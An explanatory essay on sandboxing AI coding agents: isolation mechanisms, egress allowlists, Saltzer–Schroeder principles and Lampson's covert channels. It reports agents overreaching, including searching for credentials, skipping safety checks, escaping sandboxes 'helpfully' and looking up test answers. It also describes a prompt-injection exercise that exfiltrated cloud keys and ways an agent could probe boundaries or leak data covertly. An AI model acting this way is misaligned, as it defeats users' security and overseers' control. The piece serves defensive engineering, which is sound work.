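# Whether Sandboxing Is a Sound Security Model for Autonomous AI Agents

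## What a sandbox is and what makes a security model sound

Sandboxing means running a program under enforced limits on which files it can read or change, which machines it can contact, and which other programs it can start. Browsers and phones use it to run code that their owners did not write and have not checked. More recently, software companies have applied it to AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result, and act again. Unlike most of the programs that engineers used to sandbox, an agent pursues a goal and tends to look for another way to reach it when one is blocked.

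People disagree about whether a sandbox is a sound basis for security under those conditions, and much of the disagreement comes from how they use the words "sandbox" and "sound". They mean at least two different things by "sandbox", and they often say "sound" when they mean "helpful" or "unbreakable".

### A coding agent on a laptop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and writes the loop out as an algorithm. The runtime, the ordinary program around the model, assembles a list of messages from its standing instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model, which returns text. If that text contains a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. The loop ends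 when the model signals that it has finished or when the runtime reaches its step limit.

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test in a project on her laptop. The agent runs the test, reads the error, edits a source file, and runs the test again. It gets a different error, which it uses to decide its next edit. The laptop also holds her other projects, her SSH keys, and a file with the keys to her employer's cloud account. Because the agent runs under her user account, any command it issues can read that file, although the agent doesn't need it to fix the test.

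The model only emits text, and the runtime acts on it. A binding limit on the agent therefore has to be enforced in the runtime or below it, in the operating system. A standing instruction not to read the home directory is only more text in the model's input, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override it.

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. In the example, it extends well past the laptop, because the keys open a cloud account that a whole company may depend on. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), an engineering report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, splits the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the size of the damage. According to the report, better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain access and ability. A company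 can try to limit the damage by having a person approve each action, but Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more of them they saw. The alternative is containment, which limits what the agent is able to do instead of watching what it does.

### Boundary, policy and lifetime

Designing a sandbox means choosing a boundary, a policy and a lifetime. The boundary is the mechanism that separates the program from everything else. It might be the computer's own kernel (the core of the operating system, through which programs reach files, devices and the network) or a virtual machine with its own kernel. The policy lists what may cross the boundary. For example, it might allow access to the project folder but not the rest of the home directory, and to the package registry but no other server. The lifetime determines how long the environment lasts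 and what carries over to the next run.

Cardoso's *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (2026) warns that people conflate separate decisions about sandboxing and choose badly as a result. For example, if the developer runs her agent in a virtual machine and mounts her whole home directory inside it, the boundary is strong but the policy exposes her cloud keys to the agent. If she writes a careful policy but lets the agent keep a memory file between sessions, an attacker's instruction saved in that file will be loaded every time the agent starts. Anthropic expects this danger to grow as more of an agent's state persists.

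AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* describes a sandbox as an enforceable contract around one execution. The contract fixes what the program may observe, consume and affect, and which components enforce those limits. The agent's code can be faulty or even hostile as long as the contract holds.

The word "sandbox" has a broad and a narrow sense, which differ in how strong the enforcement must be. In the broad sense, a sandbox is any enforced limit on what a program can reach. Pirch and colleagues use the word this way when they define sandboxing as restricting the environment in which a model or its tools run, whatever the means. This sense also covers jai, a small Linux tool from Stanford that starts an agent on the user's own machine. *Run the agent. Keep your files* explains that, by default, jai keeps the working directory writable and sends changes to the rest of the home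 directory to a copy-on-write layer, which leaves the originals untouched. In the narrow sense, a sandbox is a separate environment. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* even requires hardware virtualization to enforce the boundary. By its definition, if security depends on the host's kernel, "it is not a sandbox", which excludes ordinary containers as well as jai.

So two people can agree on every fact about the developer's laptop and still disagree about whether she has sandboxed her agent. The recommendation to skip sandboxing and protect the files instead makes sense only if "sandboxing" has its narrow sense, because in the broad sense protecting the files is also sandboxing. The broad sense is better for asking what a given limit achieves, and where the separate environment matters, one can call it a "separate environment".

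### What soundness requires

Logicians call an argument sound when its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. In a security model, the conclusion is a guarantee, for instance that nothing the agent does will change a file outside the project folder. The premises are the assumptions meant to support that guarantee, for instance that the kernel enforces file permissions correctly, that no process outside the sandbox runs commands on the agent's behalf, and that the developer does not copy the agent's output over her other files without reading it. The model is sound if the guarantee follows from the stated assumptions and the assumptions hold in use.

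Either the inference or the assumptions can be wrong. The inference fails if the developer concludes that her keys cannot leave the laptop because the agent may contact only approved hosts, since an approved host may accept uploads from anyone. False assumptions are harder to notice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there. But the program read a project's settings at startup, before the question appeared, and a hostile project could use those settings to run a command of its own. This broke the assumption that nothing in the folder takes effect until the user answers. Anthropic received reports of the problem between mid-2025 and January 2026.

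Engineers write their assumptions down in a threat model, which states what a system protects, from whom and under which conditions. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the sandbox's limits to hold. Soundness depends on both, so the same tool on the same laptop can be sound for one purpose and unsound for another.

Whether a sandbox is sound depends first on the asset it is meant to protect. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) divides security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. jai's default mode protects against unauthorized modification but hardly at all against unauthorized release. According to jai's *FAQ*, the copy-on-write layer preserves the original files, but the agent runs as the user and can read whatever she can, including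 SSH keys and API tokens. The default mode may well be sound for protecting a developer's other projects, but it is not sound for keeping her cloud keys secret. jai's makers tell users who need confidentiality to choose its strict mode, in which the agent runs as a different user.

Soundness also depends on the adversary. The same makers direct anyone who faces a determined one to a proper container or a virtual machine. It also depends on the channels by which information can leave. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish complete isolation, where no information or control flows between compartments, from confinement, where a borrowed program may use some data but cannot release it. The developer's agent can hardly have complete isolation if the model runs on a remote service, because the runtime must send that service the text of whatever the agent reads. She wants something closer to confinement,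 and a claim of confinement is less reliable the more outgoing channels it leaves out.

A security measure can be useful without being sound. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a setting in which a language model acts as a classifier, approving or blocking the agent's riskier actions in the user's place. In the company's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of a set of 52 dangerous ones from real sessions. That is a large improvement over no check at all, but it is not a guarantee. Even a better score would not be one, because a test covers only the attacks it includes. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (a 2026 commentary) reports that a commissioned evaluation recorded no successful attack of one important type against a newer model in this mode, and that a researcher then published an attack that worked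 in most of a handful of runs. This matters in practice because Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026, as Willison reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A security model can also be sound but useless. An agent with no access to files or the network poses no threat to the laptop, but it also can't fix the test. Soundness is a weaker standard than perfection, which would require a guarantee that rests on no assumptions. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that nobody should expect such a guarantee, because preventing all unauthorized use is a negative goal. To prove that a system achieves it, someone would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

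### Design principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws rarer and less serious. Most of these principles apply directly to the laptop.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. The test-fixing agent needs the project folder, the test runner and perhaps a package registry. It does not need the cloud keys, and if they never enter its environment, the agent cannot send them out from there, whether through error, trickery or its own initiative. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the designer lists what the agent may reach and refuses the rest. If she forgets something the agent needs, the agent is refused access and somebody notices, whereas a file left off a list of forbidden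 files stays open without any warning. jai's default mode hides some files that are known to be sensitive, but by jai's own account nobody can list them all.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Pirch and colleagues apply nearly the same rule to agents. They argue that a sandbox is effective only if all relevant effects pass through it, and that it no longer protects completely once a tool can reach an unrestricted shell or an unfiltered channel. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small enough to inspect line by line, because ordinary use seldom exercises improper access paths and so seldom reveals them. One participant used this argument to defend jai in a March 2026 Hacker News thread, *Go hard on agents, not on your filesystem*. He wrote that because Claude Code is an enormous program, jai, with fewer than 3,000 lines of human-written code, adds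 a meaningful further layer.

Open design means that security must not depend on an attacker's ignorance of the mechanism. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys for one lock, as when an agent may prepare a release but a person must send it out. Least common mechanism means sharing as little as possible between users, because each shared part, such as a temporary folder that two agents write to, is a potential path for information. Psychological acceptability, the last of the eight, means that protection must be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly. The makers of jai write, "If containment isn't easier than YOLO mode, nobody will bother", where YOLO mode means running the agent with no checks.

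Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The neglect of those two is a problem for agents. Least privilege limits the damage even when the rest of the design is poor, but any claim that a boundary holds depends on complete mediation.

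### Four sources of harm

A threat model has to specify what might go wrong, and with agents there are four rather different possibilities. The list below follows the one Anthropic used when designing auto mode, with the example filled in.

**An agent can make a mistake.** It might delete a folder that it takes for leftover test output, when the folder contains a week of the developer's uncommitted work. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that was told to clean up old branches and deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only her local copies.

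In a **prompt injection**, an attacker writes text that the agent reads and follows as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the malicious instruction is in the prompt itself, from indirect injection, where it is in outside material that the model processes. On the laptop, an indirect injection could be a line in a software package's documentation saying that the tests will pass once the reader has posted the contents of the credentials file to a certain address. The model receives the developer's request and the attacker's line in one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which one has authority.

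Direct injection can be just as effective. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to encode the cloud credentials file and send it to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 tries. Chhabra and colleagues treat the end user as the attacker in direct injection, but in this exercise the end user was the first victim. The distinction between direct and indirect injection is therefore better understood as describing where the text entered. They also recognize an "unintentional" injection, in which a badly worded request overrides the system's instructions. That belongs with the mistakes because no attacker is involved.

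**Overreach** occurs when the agent understands the goal but takes steps toward it that nobody authorized. If the test fails because it needs a cloud database, the agent might search the disk, find the developer's keys, and connect with them to make the test pass. Anthropic has logged similar incidents. One agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, and another retried a failed deployment with a flag that skips the safety check. The company says such behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

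**Deliberate work against the boundary** occurs when the agent pursues a goal of its own and the sandbox is in its way. The agent might test which restrictions are actually enforced, copy the keys for later use, or leave behind a script that runs after the session ends. Anthropic wrote in March 2026, before that summer's incidents, that it did not currently see models with goals of their own in practice.

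The list omits users who tell the agent to cause harm. Anthropic treats user misuse as a separate category, which is right for assigning blame, but the sandbox has to block the same commands whether or not the user intended the harm.

For someone building a sandbox, the four threats differ in how they reach its weak points. Imagine a sandbox with one unguarded path among a thousand guarded ones. Mistakes lead down that path about as often as chance and habit would. An injected instruction leads there if the attacker already knew of the path, and Pirch and colleagues assume that attackers know an open-source agent's code and default settings in full. An overreaching agent finds the path if it lies on the way to making a test pass. An agent trying to get past the boundary keeps looking until it finds the path or something stops it. The sandbox may be sound under a threat model that includes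 only mistakes, but adding any of the other three can make it unsound without any change to the software.

Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar distinction half a century ago. They excluded mechanisms that only prevent accidents from their definition of protection, because a mechanism that a user can bypass on purpose gives little protection against a user who wants to bypass it. A commenter on Hacker News made the same point about agents, saying that strongly worded signs can be great for safety but are close to meaningless for security.

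### When an agent breaks out to be helpful

Anthropic reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. It is not obvious which of the four sources this belongs under, even though they look distinct on paper.

Suppose the policy on the laptop blocks the network, and the test needs a package that is not installed. The agent finds a helper process outside the sandbox that will run commands for it, uses that process to fetch the package, fixes the test and truthfully reports what it did. The agent's aim makes this overreach, but it still found and used a hole in the boundary, just as an agent working against the boundary would.

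The agent's aim does affect what happens before and after. The overreaching agent would presumably have used a permitted route to the package if there had been one, and it has no reason to go on once the test passes. It may also respond to a plain refusal. Auto mode partly relies on this. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, it stops the agent and calls a person (Anthropic). An agent with a goal of its own would have less reason to comply, and some reason to hide what it was doing.

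The difference doesn't matter at the boundary, though, because the helper process either runs the command or refuses it, whatever the reason for the request. An agent's aim helps predict how often and how persistently it will try to get past the boundary, but only its technique determines whether it succeeds. A threat model therefore can't safely assume that nothing will probe the sandbox just because nobody involved is malicious. With a goal-directed agent, that assumption may be false on the first day of use.

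A model can overreach without crossing a boundary. Anthropic also mentions a model that searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. If the model had permission to read that history, the search broke no limits.

### Why an ordinary web server is simpler

A web server runs code that its programmers fixed in advance. The code can contain mistakes, and outsiders can attack the server, sometimes with input that it wrongly treats as commands, an attack similar to prompt injection. But the server has no task that it might pursue too far. If it cannot open a file, it returns an error and waits for the next request. It does not overreach or deliberately work against the boundary unless an attacker has taken control of it.

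Security engineering already deals with adaptive adversaries, since a web server's sandbox faces an intelligent opponent after a break-in. An agent, however, is an adaptive process that is inside the sandbox from the start, with the user's own authority. This makes the time-sharing computers of the 1970s a closer precedent than the web server. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that an intruder on such a machine might be one of its legitimate users, and Pirch and colleagues likewise treat the language model as an untrusted user whom the system must hold to its rules whatever that user attempts.

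Where an agent runs matters as much as the program itself. When Claude runs code for the chat service claude.ai, it uses a container on the company's servers, where files last for one session and the user's machine is inaccessible. Anthropic describes this as a "more traditional threat model", in which it protects its own infrastructure and keeps customers separate from each other. The agent there is as goal-directed as the one on the laptop, but it cannot reach the developer's keys or her other projects.

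### The two positions

One side in the dispute holds that containing highly adaptive agents is inherently limited, because an agent that keeps searching for a way out will eventually find one the designers left open, and models are getting better at searching. On this view, a sandbox can delay an agent and reduce the damage, but a deployment's security should not depend on it.

The other side holds that file-system protections and scoped access give most of the practical value of a separate environment with far less overhead. Scoped access means permissions and credentials that cover only one task, resource, operation or period. On this view, the common harms are lost files and misused keys, and a light measure that people use prevents more of them than a strong one they avoid.

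## How different sandboxes enforce their limits

A program cannot access the disk or the network card directly. To read a file, open a connection or start another program, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the program has permission and then either performs the operation or returns an error. Most sandboxes control what happens between the system call and its effect.

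Suppose the developer's failing test needs a package missing from her laptop, and the agent issues one command line that installs the package and reruns the tests. The package manager connects to the registry, downloads an archive and unpacks it into the project folder. It may also run an installation script by the package's author. The test runner then loads and executes the new code. Each step consists of system calls, and nobody on the developer's side has read the code that makes most of them. She wants the writes to stay inside the project folder and the connection to reach only the registry.

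### Complete mediation in practice

Complete mediation, the rule that every relevant effect must pass through the component enforcing the limit, is easy to violate without noticing.

The most common problem is that a sandbox covers only some of the agent's actions. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do local MCP servers, helper programs that give the agent extra tools. A sandbox rule against reading a credentials file therefore applies to every shell command but not to the built-in Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in all four general-purpose agents they tested. The code that checks whether the agent may open a file runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes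 over one has probably taken over the other.

Timing can also defeat a sandbox's checks. Some sandboxes use a supervisor, a separate program that inspects a system call before the kernel carries it out. If the supervisor lets the call continue, the kernel reads the arguments from the sandboxed program's memory again, and another thread may have changed them since the check. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents that closes this gap for network connections. Its supervisor copies the destination address once, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself. Where Sandlock can't rule out such a change, it refuses the call.

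A sandboxed command can have effects after it has ended. *Sandboxing*, from the code editor Zed, gives the example of an agent with write access to a project. The agent can change the project's build file, and the developer may later run that file in an ordinary terminal with her full rights. The sandbox checks and correctly allows every system call the agent makes, but the harmful calls come later, from a process outside the sandbox.

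### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs the command on the developer's own system and has the kernel refuse some of its requests. On macOS, these sandboxes usually use Apple's Seatbelt framework. Linux offers several building blocks. Bubblewrap uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own restricted view of the files and the network. Landlock lets an ordinary program confine itself and its children to listed file paths and network ports. Seccomp filters system calls, refusing some and passing others to a supervisor.

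In such a sandbox, the package manager can unpack the archive because the project folder is on the list of writable places. If the installation script tries to change a file elsewhere in the home directory, the kernel returns an error. Reads are usually less restricted. By default, Claude Code's sandbox and Zed's let commands read most of the disk, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. The mechanism could block those reads under a stricter policy.

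The command still uses the host's kernel, so the kernel belongs to the trusted computing base along with the sandbox tool and any supervisor. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this and exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model. They recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for running hostile programs from different customers on one machine. gVisor's developers, who offer a rival design, also object that a system-call filter must allow every call the program needs, so a filter general enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel. A coding agent that may run any build tool needs a filter that general.

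The main attraction is low overhead. On a workstation with a six-core laptop processor, Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command and found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, while Docker, the common container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. The database Redis ran at almost its normal speed under Sandlock and at about 76% of it under Docker. But Sandlock was slower than Docker when its supervisor handled every network message, with a median round trip of 55 microseconds against Docker's 19. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock themselves, and they call the evaluation preliminary.

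Compatibility is less predictable. Python, Node and the test runner pytest ran unmodified under Sandlock once they had access to their temporary folders. But Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Plain SSH and most database drivers don't either, even when the user has approved the host. For these tools, Anthropic suggests excluding the command from the sandbox, which lets it run with the user's full access. If the developer's tests need a database, she may have to exempt the command that runs the unread code.

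### Containers

A container gives the command its own file tree, built from a stored image, and its own view of processes and the network. The developer mounts her project folder into it. Her home directory isn't there, so an installation script can't find her cloud keys unless she has mounted them or passed them in as environment variables. This protects secrets better than a process sandbox that can read most of the disk.

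A container's system calls still go to the host's kernel, and containers started from the same image on one machine also share the kernel's cached copies of the image's files. A kernel flaw can therefore defeat a container just as it can a process sandbox. The trusted computing base also includes the container runtime, the software that creates containers and sets their limits. Anyone who can send it commands can usually get around those limits, and Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control socket amounts to access to the host.

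Starting a container takes roughly a quarter of a second, based on Wang and Zheng's figures. The delay is noticeable if an agent creates a new container for every short command, but it occurs only once if the agent keeps one container open for the whole session. Over a longer period, maintaining an image with the right tools is probably a bigger burden than the startup delay.

### A kernel in user space

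gVisor puts a second kernel between the command and the host's kernel. The second kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in the language Go. It intercepts the command's system calls and carries them out with its own code. When the test runner asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and the host's kernel receives no request. A companion process manages access to the project files, and the download passes through the Sentry's own network code before it leaves through a virtual network device.

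gVisor's *Security Model* requires that no system call from the command pass directly to the host. The Sentry makes its own calls to the host, but only from a short list. To break out through the kernel, an attacker would need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, which share no code. *Security Model* also lists several attacks that gVisor does not stop. A flaw in the container runtime could start the container without gVisor. Side channels, which leak information through shared hardware such as the processor, remain open. An attacker inside the sandbox can still use any access that the sandbox's configuration grants.

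The drawback is that a command can't use a kernel feature until someone has rewritten it in the Sentry. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) suggests this matters less than it used to. Perot and Chen ran three different agents, a Chrome browser and Docker inside gVisor. One multi-container application needed fixed network addresses because its usual name lookup didn't work there, and Docker needed special settings. They wrote the demonstration for gVisor's own site, so it shows what a determined expert can get running but doesn't measure how often an ordinary build fails.

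### MicroVMs

In a microVM, the package manager's system calls go to a guest kernel that serves only that VM. The guest kernel uses a virtual disk and a virtual network card. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, translates its disk writes and network traffic into operations on the real hardware. The processor keeps the guest separate from the host. If the installation script exploits a kernel flaw, it damages the guest kernel and leaves the host kernel intact.

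With a virtual machine, the host's kernel no longer has to withstand the command's system calls directly, but the hypervisor and the code behind the virtual devices must work correctly. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* ranks a virtual machine as the strongest separation among its options and the one that takes the most effort to set up. gVisor's developers are more cautious, noting that the code imitating a device can be more complex than a simple system call and that supporting programs on the host often run without a sandbox of their own. They have an interest in the comparison, but the point is fair, because a microVM's isolation can be no stronger than its interface to the host.

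A virtual machine must also reserve memory and boot a full kernel. Wang and Zheng list startup times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, a widely used microVM system, and about 200 for gVisor, but they don't explain how they got either number. If the Firecracker figure is roughly right, a microVM can start faster than a Docker container, and the main reason not to use one is the work of setting it up and moving files in and out.

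### A machine with no network

The developer could also cut the connection altogether. The install step then fails unless she has supplied the package in advance. The tests run normally unless they call a remote service. If the model runs remotely, the relay that carries its text and commands remains an open channel.

Blocking an agent's network access is a policy, so its strength depends on what enforces it. In a process sandbox, the kernel enforces it, while a virtual machine can be set up without a network card. The people who carry results out of the sandbox are also part of the trusted computing base, because a file the agent produced can do harm wherever someone opens it. Even without a network, the agent can destroy anything it can write to.

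Wang and Zheng suggest a compromise that suits the example, in which the sandbox allows network access during installation and withdraws it when the test runner starts, since testing often does not need it. This prevents the package's code from sending anything out during the tests, but its installation script has already run with network access.

The table sets the five designs side by side. The start-up times are those of Wang and Zheng, who measured only the first two.

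| Design | Shared with the host | Trusted computing base | What defeats it | Start-up time | Compatibility and convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, disk, installed programs | Host kernel, sandbox tool, any supervisor | A kernel flaw; a process left outside | About 5 ms added | Many build tools run; some need an exemption |
| Container | Kernel, cached image files, mounted folders | Host kernel, container runtime | A kernel flaw; control of the runtime | Roughly 250 ms | Someone has to maintain an image |
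| gVisor | Hardware, mounted folders, a narrow part of the kernel | Sentry, host kernel, container runtime | Flaws in both kernels together; a runtime flaw; side channels | About 200 ms, method not given | Some kernel features are missing |
| MicroVM | Hardware, hypervisor, mounted folders | Hypervisor, device code, processor | A flaw in any of these; side channels | About 100 ms, method not given | Reserved memory and the most set-up work |
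| No network | Depends on the design underneath | Whatever keeps the network off; people who carry files out | A forgotten channel; harm to files inside | None of its own | No downloads; a remote model needs a relay |

Two weaknesses appear across the rows, and a stronger kernel boundary fixes neither. Anthropic notes that any design with a writable project folder lets the agent alter that project, and that any design with a network connection can leak what the agent can read.

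### Allowlists and proxies

Perot and Chen's demonstration includes a harmless example of such a leak. One of their agents, running inside gVisor, took a screenshot of a website, but its chat interface could not display the image. The agent uploaded it to a temporary image-hosting service, which nobody had told it to use, and replied with the link. gVisor was working as designed when it let the file leave the machine, since this was an ordinary upload.

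The safest starting point for controlling network access is to block every connection except the few that the task needs. The list of permitted destinations is called an egress allowlist. For the example command, it might contain only the package registry. Filtering by IP address and port is too coarse because different services can share an address. Most agent sandboxes therefore send traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections on the command's behalf and can check the hostname.

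Claude Code's sandbox combines network restrictions enforced by the kernel with a proxy that checks each connection. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the outside, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks nearly everything except the path to the proxy. Settings in the command's environment direct tools such as the package manager to the proxy. When the package manager requests a connection to the registry, the proxy compares the host name with the allowlist and opens the connection if it matches. A program that ignores these settings fails to connect because the kernel leaves it no other route.

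The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, where it has the network access that the command lacks. It is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and a mistake in it can let code get around the sandbox's limits. Until version 2.1.284 of Claude Code, the proxy connected to whatever address an approved name led to, even one on the developer's own machine. It now refuses most such addresses. Anthropic acknowledges that, by default, the proxy still relies on the host name that the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list.

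Closer inspection can make network limits stricter. Sandlock looks up each approved hostname once at the start and lets the command connect only to the resulting address. It can also restrict which pages and operations a command may use on a site. For encrypted traffic, this requires the command to accept a certificate that lets a proxy decrypt the traffic. The proxy then becomes part of the trusted computing base and can read everything sent through it, including passwords.

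OpenAI combines an allowlist with human judgement when it uses Codex, its coding agent, internally. *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Red Hat's test of two layers

Isolation and egress control are separate functions, and in July 2026 Red Hat published a test of what happens when one is missing. The company installed the same coding agent, with the same model, in three environments: a Kata microVM with no filtering of outgoing traffic; an ordinary container under OpenShell, an NVIDIA tool that combines an allowlist proxy with Landlock and seccomp; and a Kata microVM with OpenShell inside it.

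Red Hat ran two attacks in each environment. In the leak attack, a command read the environment variables, where programs often keep keys, and sent them to a server. The kernel attack exploited a Linux flaw dating from 2017 that lets an ordinary process alter the kernel's cached copy of a file it only has permission to read. To check whether the damage had spread, the testers started a new container from the same image on the same machine and looked at a marker file there. They cleared the cache between runs.

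| Protection | Leak attack | Kernel attack |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM only | Data left | Stopped |
| OpenShell only | Stopped | Damage reached another container |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped |

The microVM could not distinguish the leak from any other connection. OpenShell blocked the leak because the server was not on its allowlist, but its other protections all depended on the kernel that the second attack subverted. Red Hat adds that OpenShell's proxy and supervisor share that kernel with the agent, so such an attack might corrupt the enforcement itself.

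Red Hat sells OpenShift, the platform it ran the test on, and the article ends by recommending the combination. But the company published its scripts, so others can repeat the work. The result is believable because it follows from how the mechanisms work, but it was nearly certain in advance because each attack targeted a function that one environment lacked. It supports using both functions, but not these two products in particular, since an ordinary network policy around the microVM could have blocked the leak and a patched kernel would have stopped the other attack.

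The testers also ran the attacks directly, without the model. Red Hat presents this as the stricter choice for the leak, because it assumes the model's own caution has already failed. That is a good reason, but a fixed command stops when the proxy refuses it, whereas a goal-directed agent may try something else. The test therefore does not measure how well either layer withstands repeated attempts.

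OpenAI's *Sandbox security* covers the same two functions. It recommends running agent-written code on isolated computers, such as virtual machines, and allowing outgoing traffic only to approved destinations.

### Which agents switch a sandbox on

Agents differ in whether they use these mechanisms by default. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. It uses Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux and a separate mechanism on Windows. Package managers and test runners inherit the limits. Network access is also off by default until the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. With those settings, the example command would fail at the download, and Codex would ask the developer before going further.

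Zed's built-in agent has similar defaults. Its terminal commands can write inside the open project, except to Git's version-control records, and have no network access until the user approves it. On Windows, the protection works only inside WSL, Microsoft's Linux environment, and Zed warns that it is sometimes weaker there.

In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. Most new sessions start in auto mode, which uses a classifier that Anthropic describes as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary. So unless the developer has changed the settings, a language model may decide whether to run the example command, and no sandbox limits what the package's code does afterwards. Anthropic's cloud sessions, by contrast, run in a virtual machine with an allowlist by default.

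An enabled sandbox may still not be active when a command runs. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, and Zed may do the same on Linux, with a warning in the output. Both choices let the developer keep working, but they reverse the principle of fail-safe defaults. Sandlock won't start on a kernel that lacks the features it needs, and an administrator can set Claude Code to exit when a required component is missing.

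## The argument that containment of adaptive agents is limited

The case against relying on a sandbox doesn't need a superhuman machine. It starts from ordinary facts about a setup like the developer's laptop and has five steps:

1. A useful agent needs channels to the world outside its sandbox.
2. Each channel exposes whatever lies behind it.
3. The software that enforces the limits contains unknown flaws, and so does its configuration.
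4. An adaptive agent searches for those flaws, and it searches better as its ability and its number of attempts grow.
5. Confidence in a fixed boundary should therefore fall as agents improve.

The last step is the conclusion, which has a weak reading, that no fixed boundary deserves unconditional trust, and a strong reading, that containment is impossible. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* comes close to the strong reading by arguing that humans cannot fully control advanced AI. Deciding which reading the argument supports requires testing each step against its best objection.

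### Channels a useful agent can't do without

The agent that fixes the test has to read the project, download a package and hand back a changed file. A defender of sandboxing can object that much useful work requires less. An agent that adds up a column in a folder of sales data needs no network access. Anthropic describes the blast radius of its claude.ai container as minimal, but adds that the container also tightly limits what Claude can do.

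The objection is right about the network, but the agent still has to output the total, and any output can leak data. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on his own confidential data. The program's owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode the customer's data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill can cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. Such a leak is also harder to notice than a wrong answer, because a wrong answer leaves evidence.

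Lampson also described total isolation, a rule that would prevent all such leaks by forbidding a confined program to call any other program, including the operating system. He called it "quite impractical". The developer should still open as few channels as she can, but if she opened none, nobody could see the agent's work.

### What a channel exposes

The claim that a channel exposes whatever lies behind it should be narrowed to whatever the channel's permitted operations can reach. A developer can limit those operations by mounting a folder read-only or giving the agent a database account that cannot write. Anthropic says that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can write to live systems. The narrower claim is hard to deny, but applying it requires knowing what the permitted operations can reach. Anthropic came to regard every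 function of every approved domain as part of what an allowlist grants.

A harder problem is that some channels exist even though nobody opened them. Lampson identified three kinds of channel through which a program can leak data. Storage channels are places in the system that the confined program can write to and another program can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, have a proper purpose but can also carry leaked data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information.

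Lampson's "A Note on the Confinement Problem" describes a storage channel that lets a confined program send any data to an accomplice outside just by opening files for reading. The channel works because many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The confined program opens an agreed file to send a one and leaves it closed to send a zero. Its accomplice then tries to open the same file for writing and sees whether the attempt fails. They use two more files to stay in step. The sender uses one to signal that a bit is ready, and the receiver uses the other to confirm that it has read the bit.

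His example of a covert channel is subtler. The program alternates between heavy computation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine watches its own speed change. The signal is noisy, but the sender can use an error-correcting code to get the message through reliably as long as the effect on speed isn't zero. Such a channel may be very slow, but even at one bit per second it could send a 256-bit secret key in a little over four minutes.

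Lampson thought an operating system could block these channels if its designers listed them all and dealt with each, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list every channel in even a moderately complex system. For known channels, he proposed masking, in which the customer decides in advance what goes into them. The customer computes the bill himself, and the operating system holds the program to a prescribed pattern of activity, slowing it down or generating pointless disk accesses where necessary. Because masking could be inefficient, he suggested that customers who can tolerate some leakage could instead limit how much a covert channel can carry. According to a lecture summary from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones seemed to impose an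 unreasonable performance penalty.

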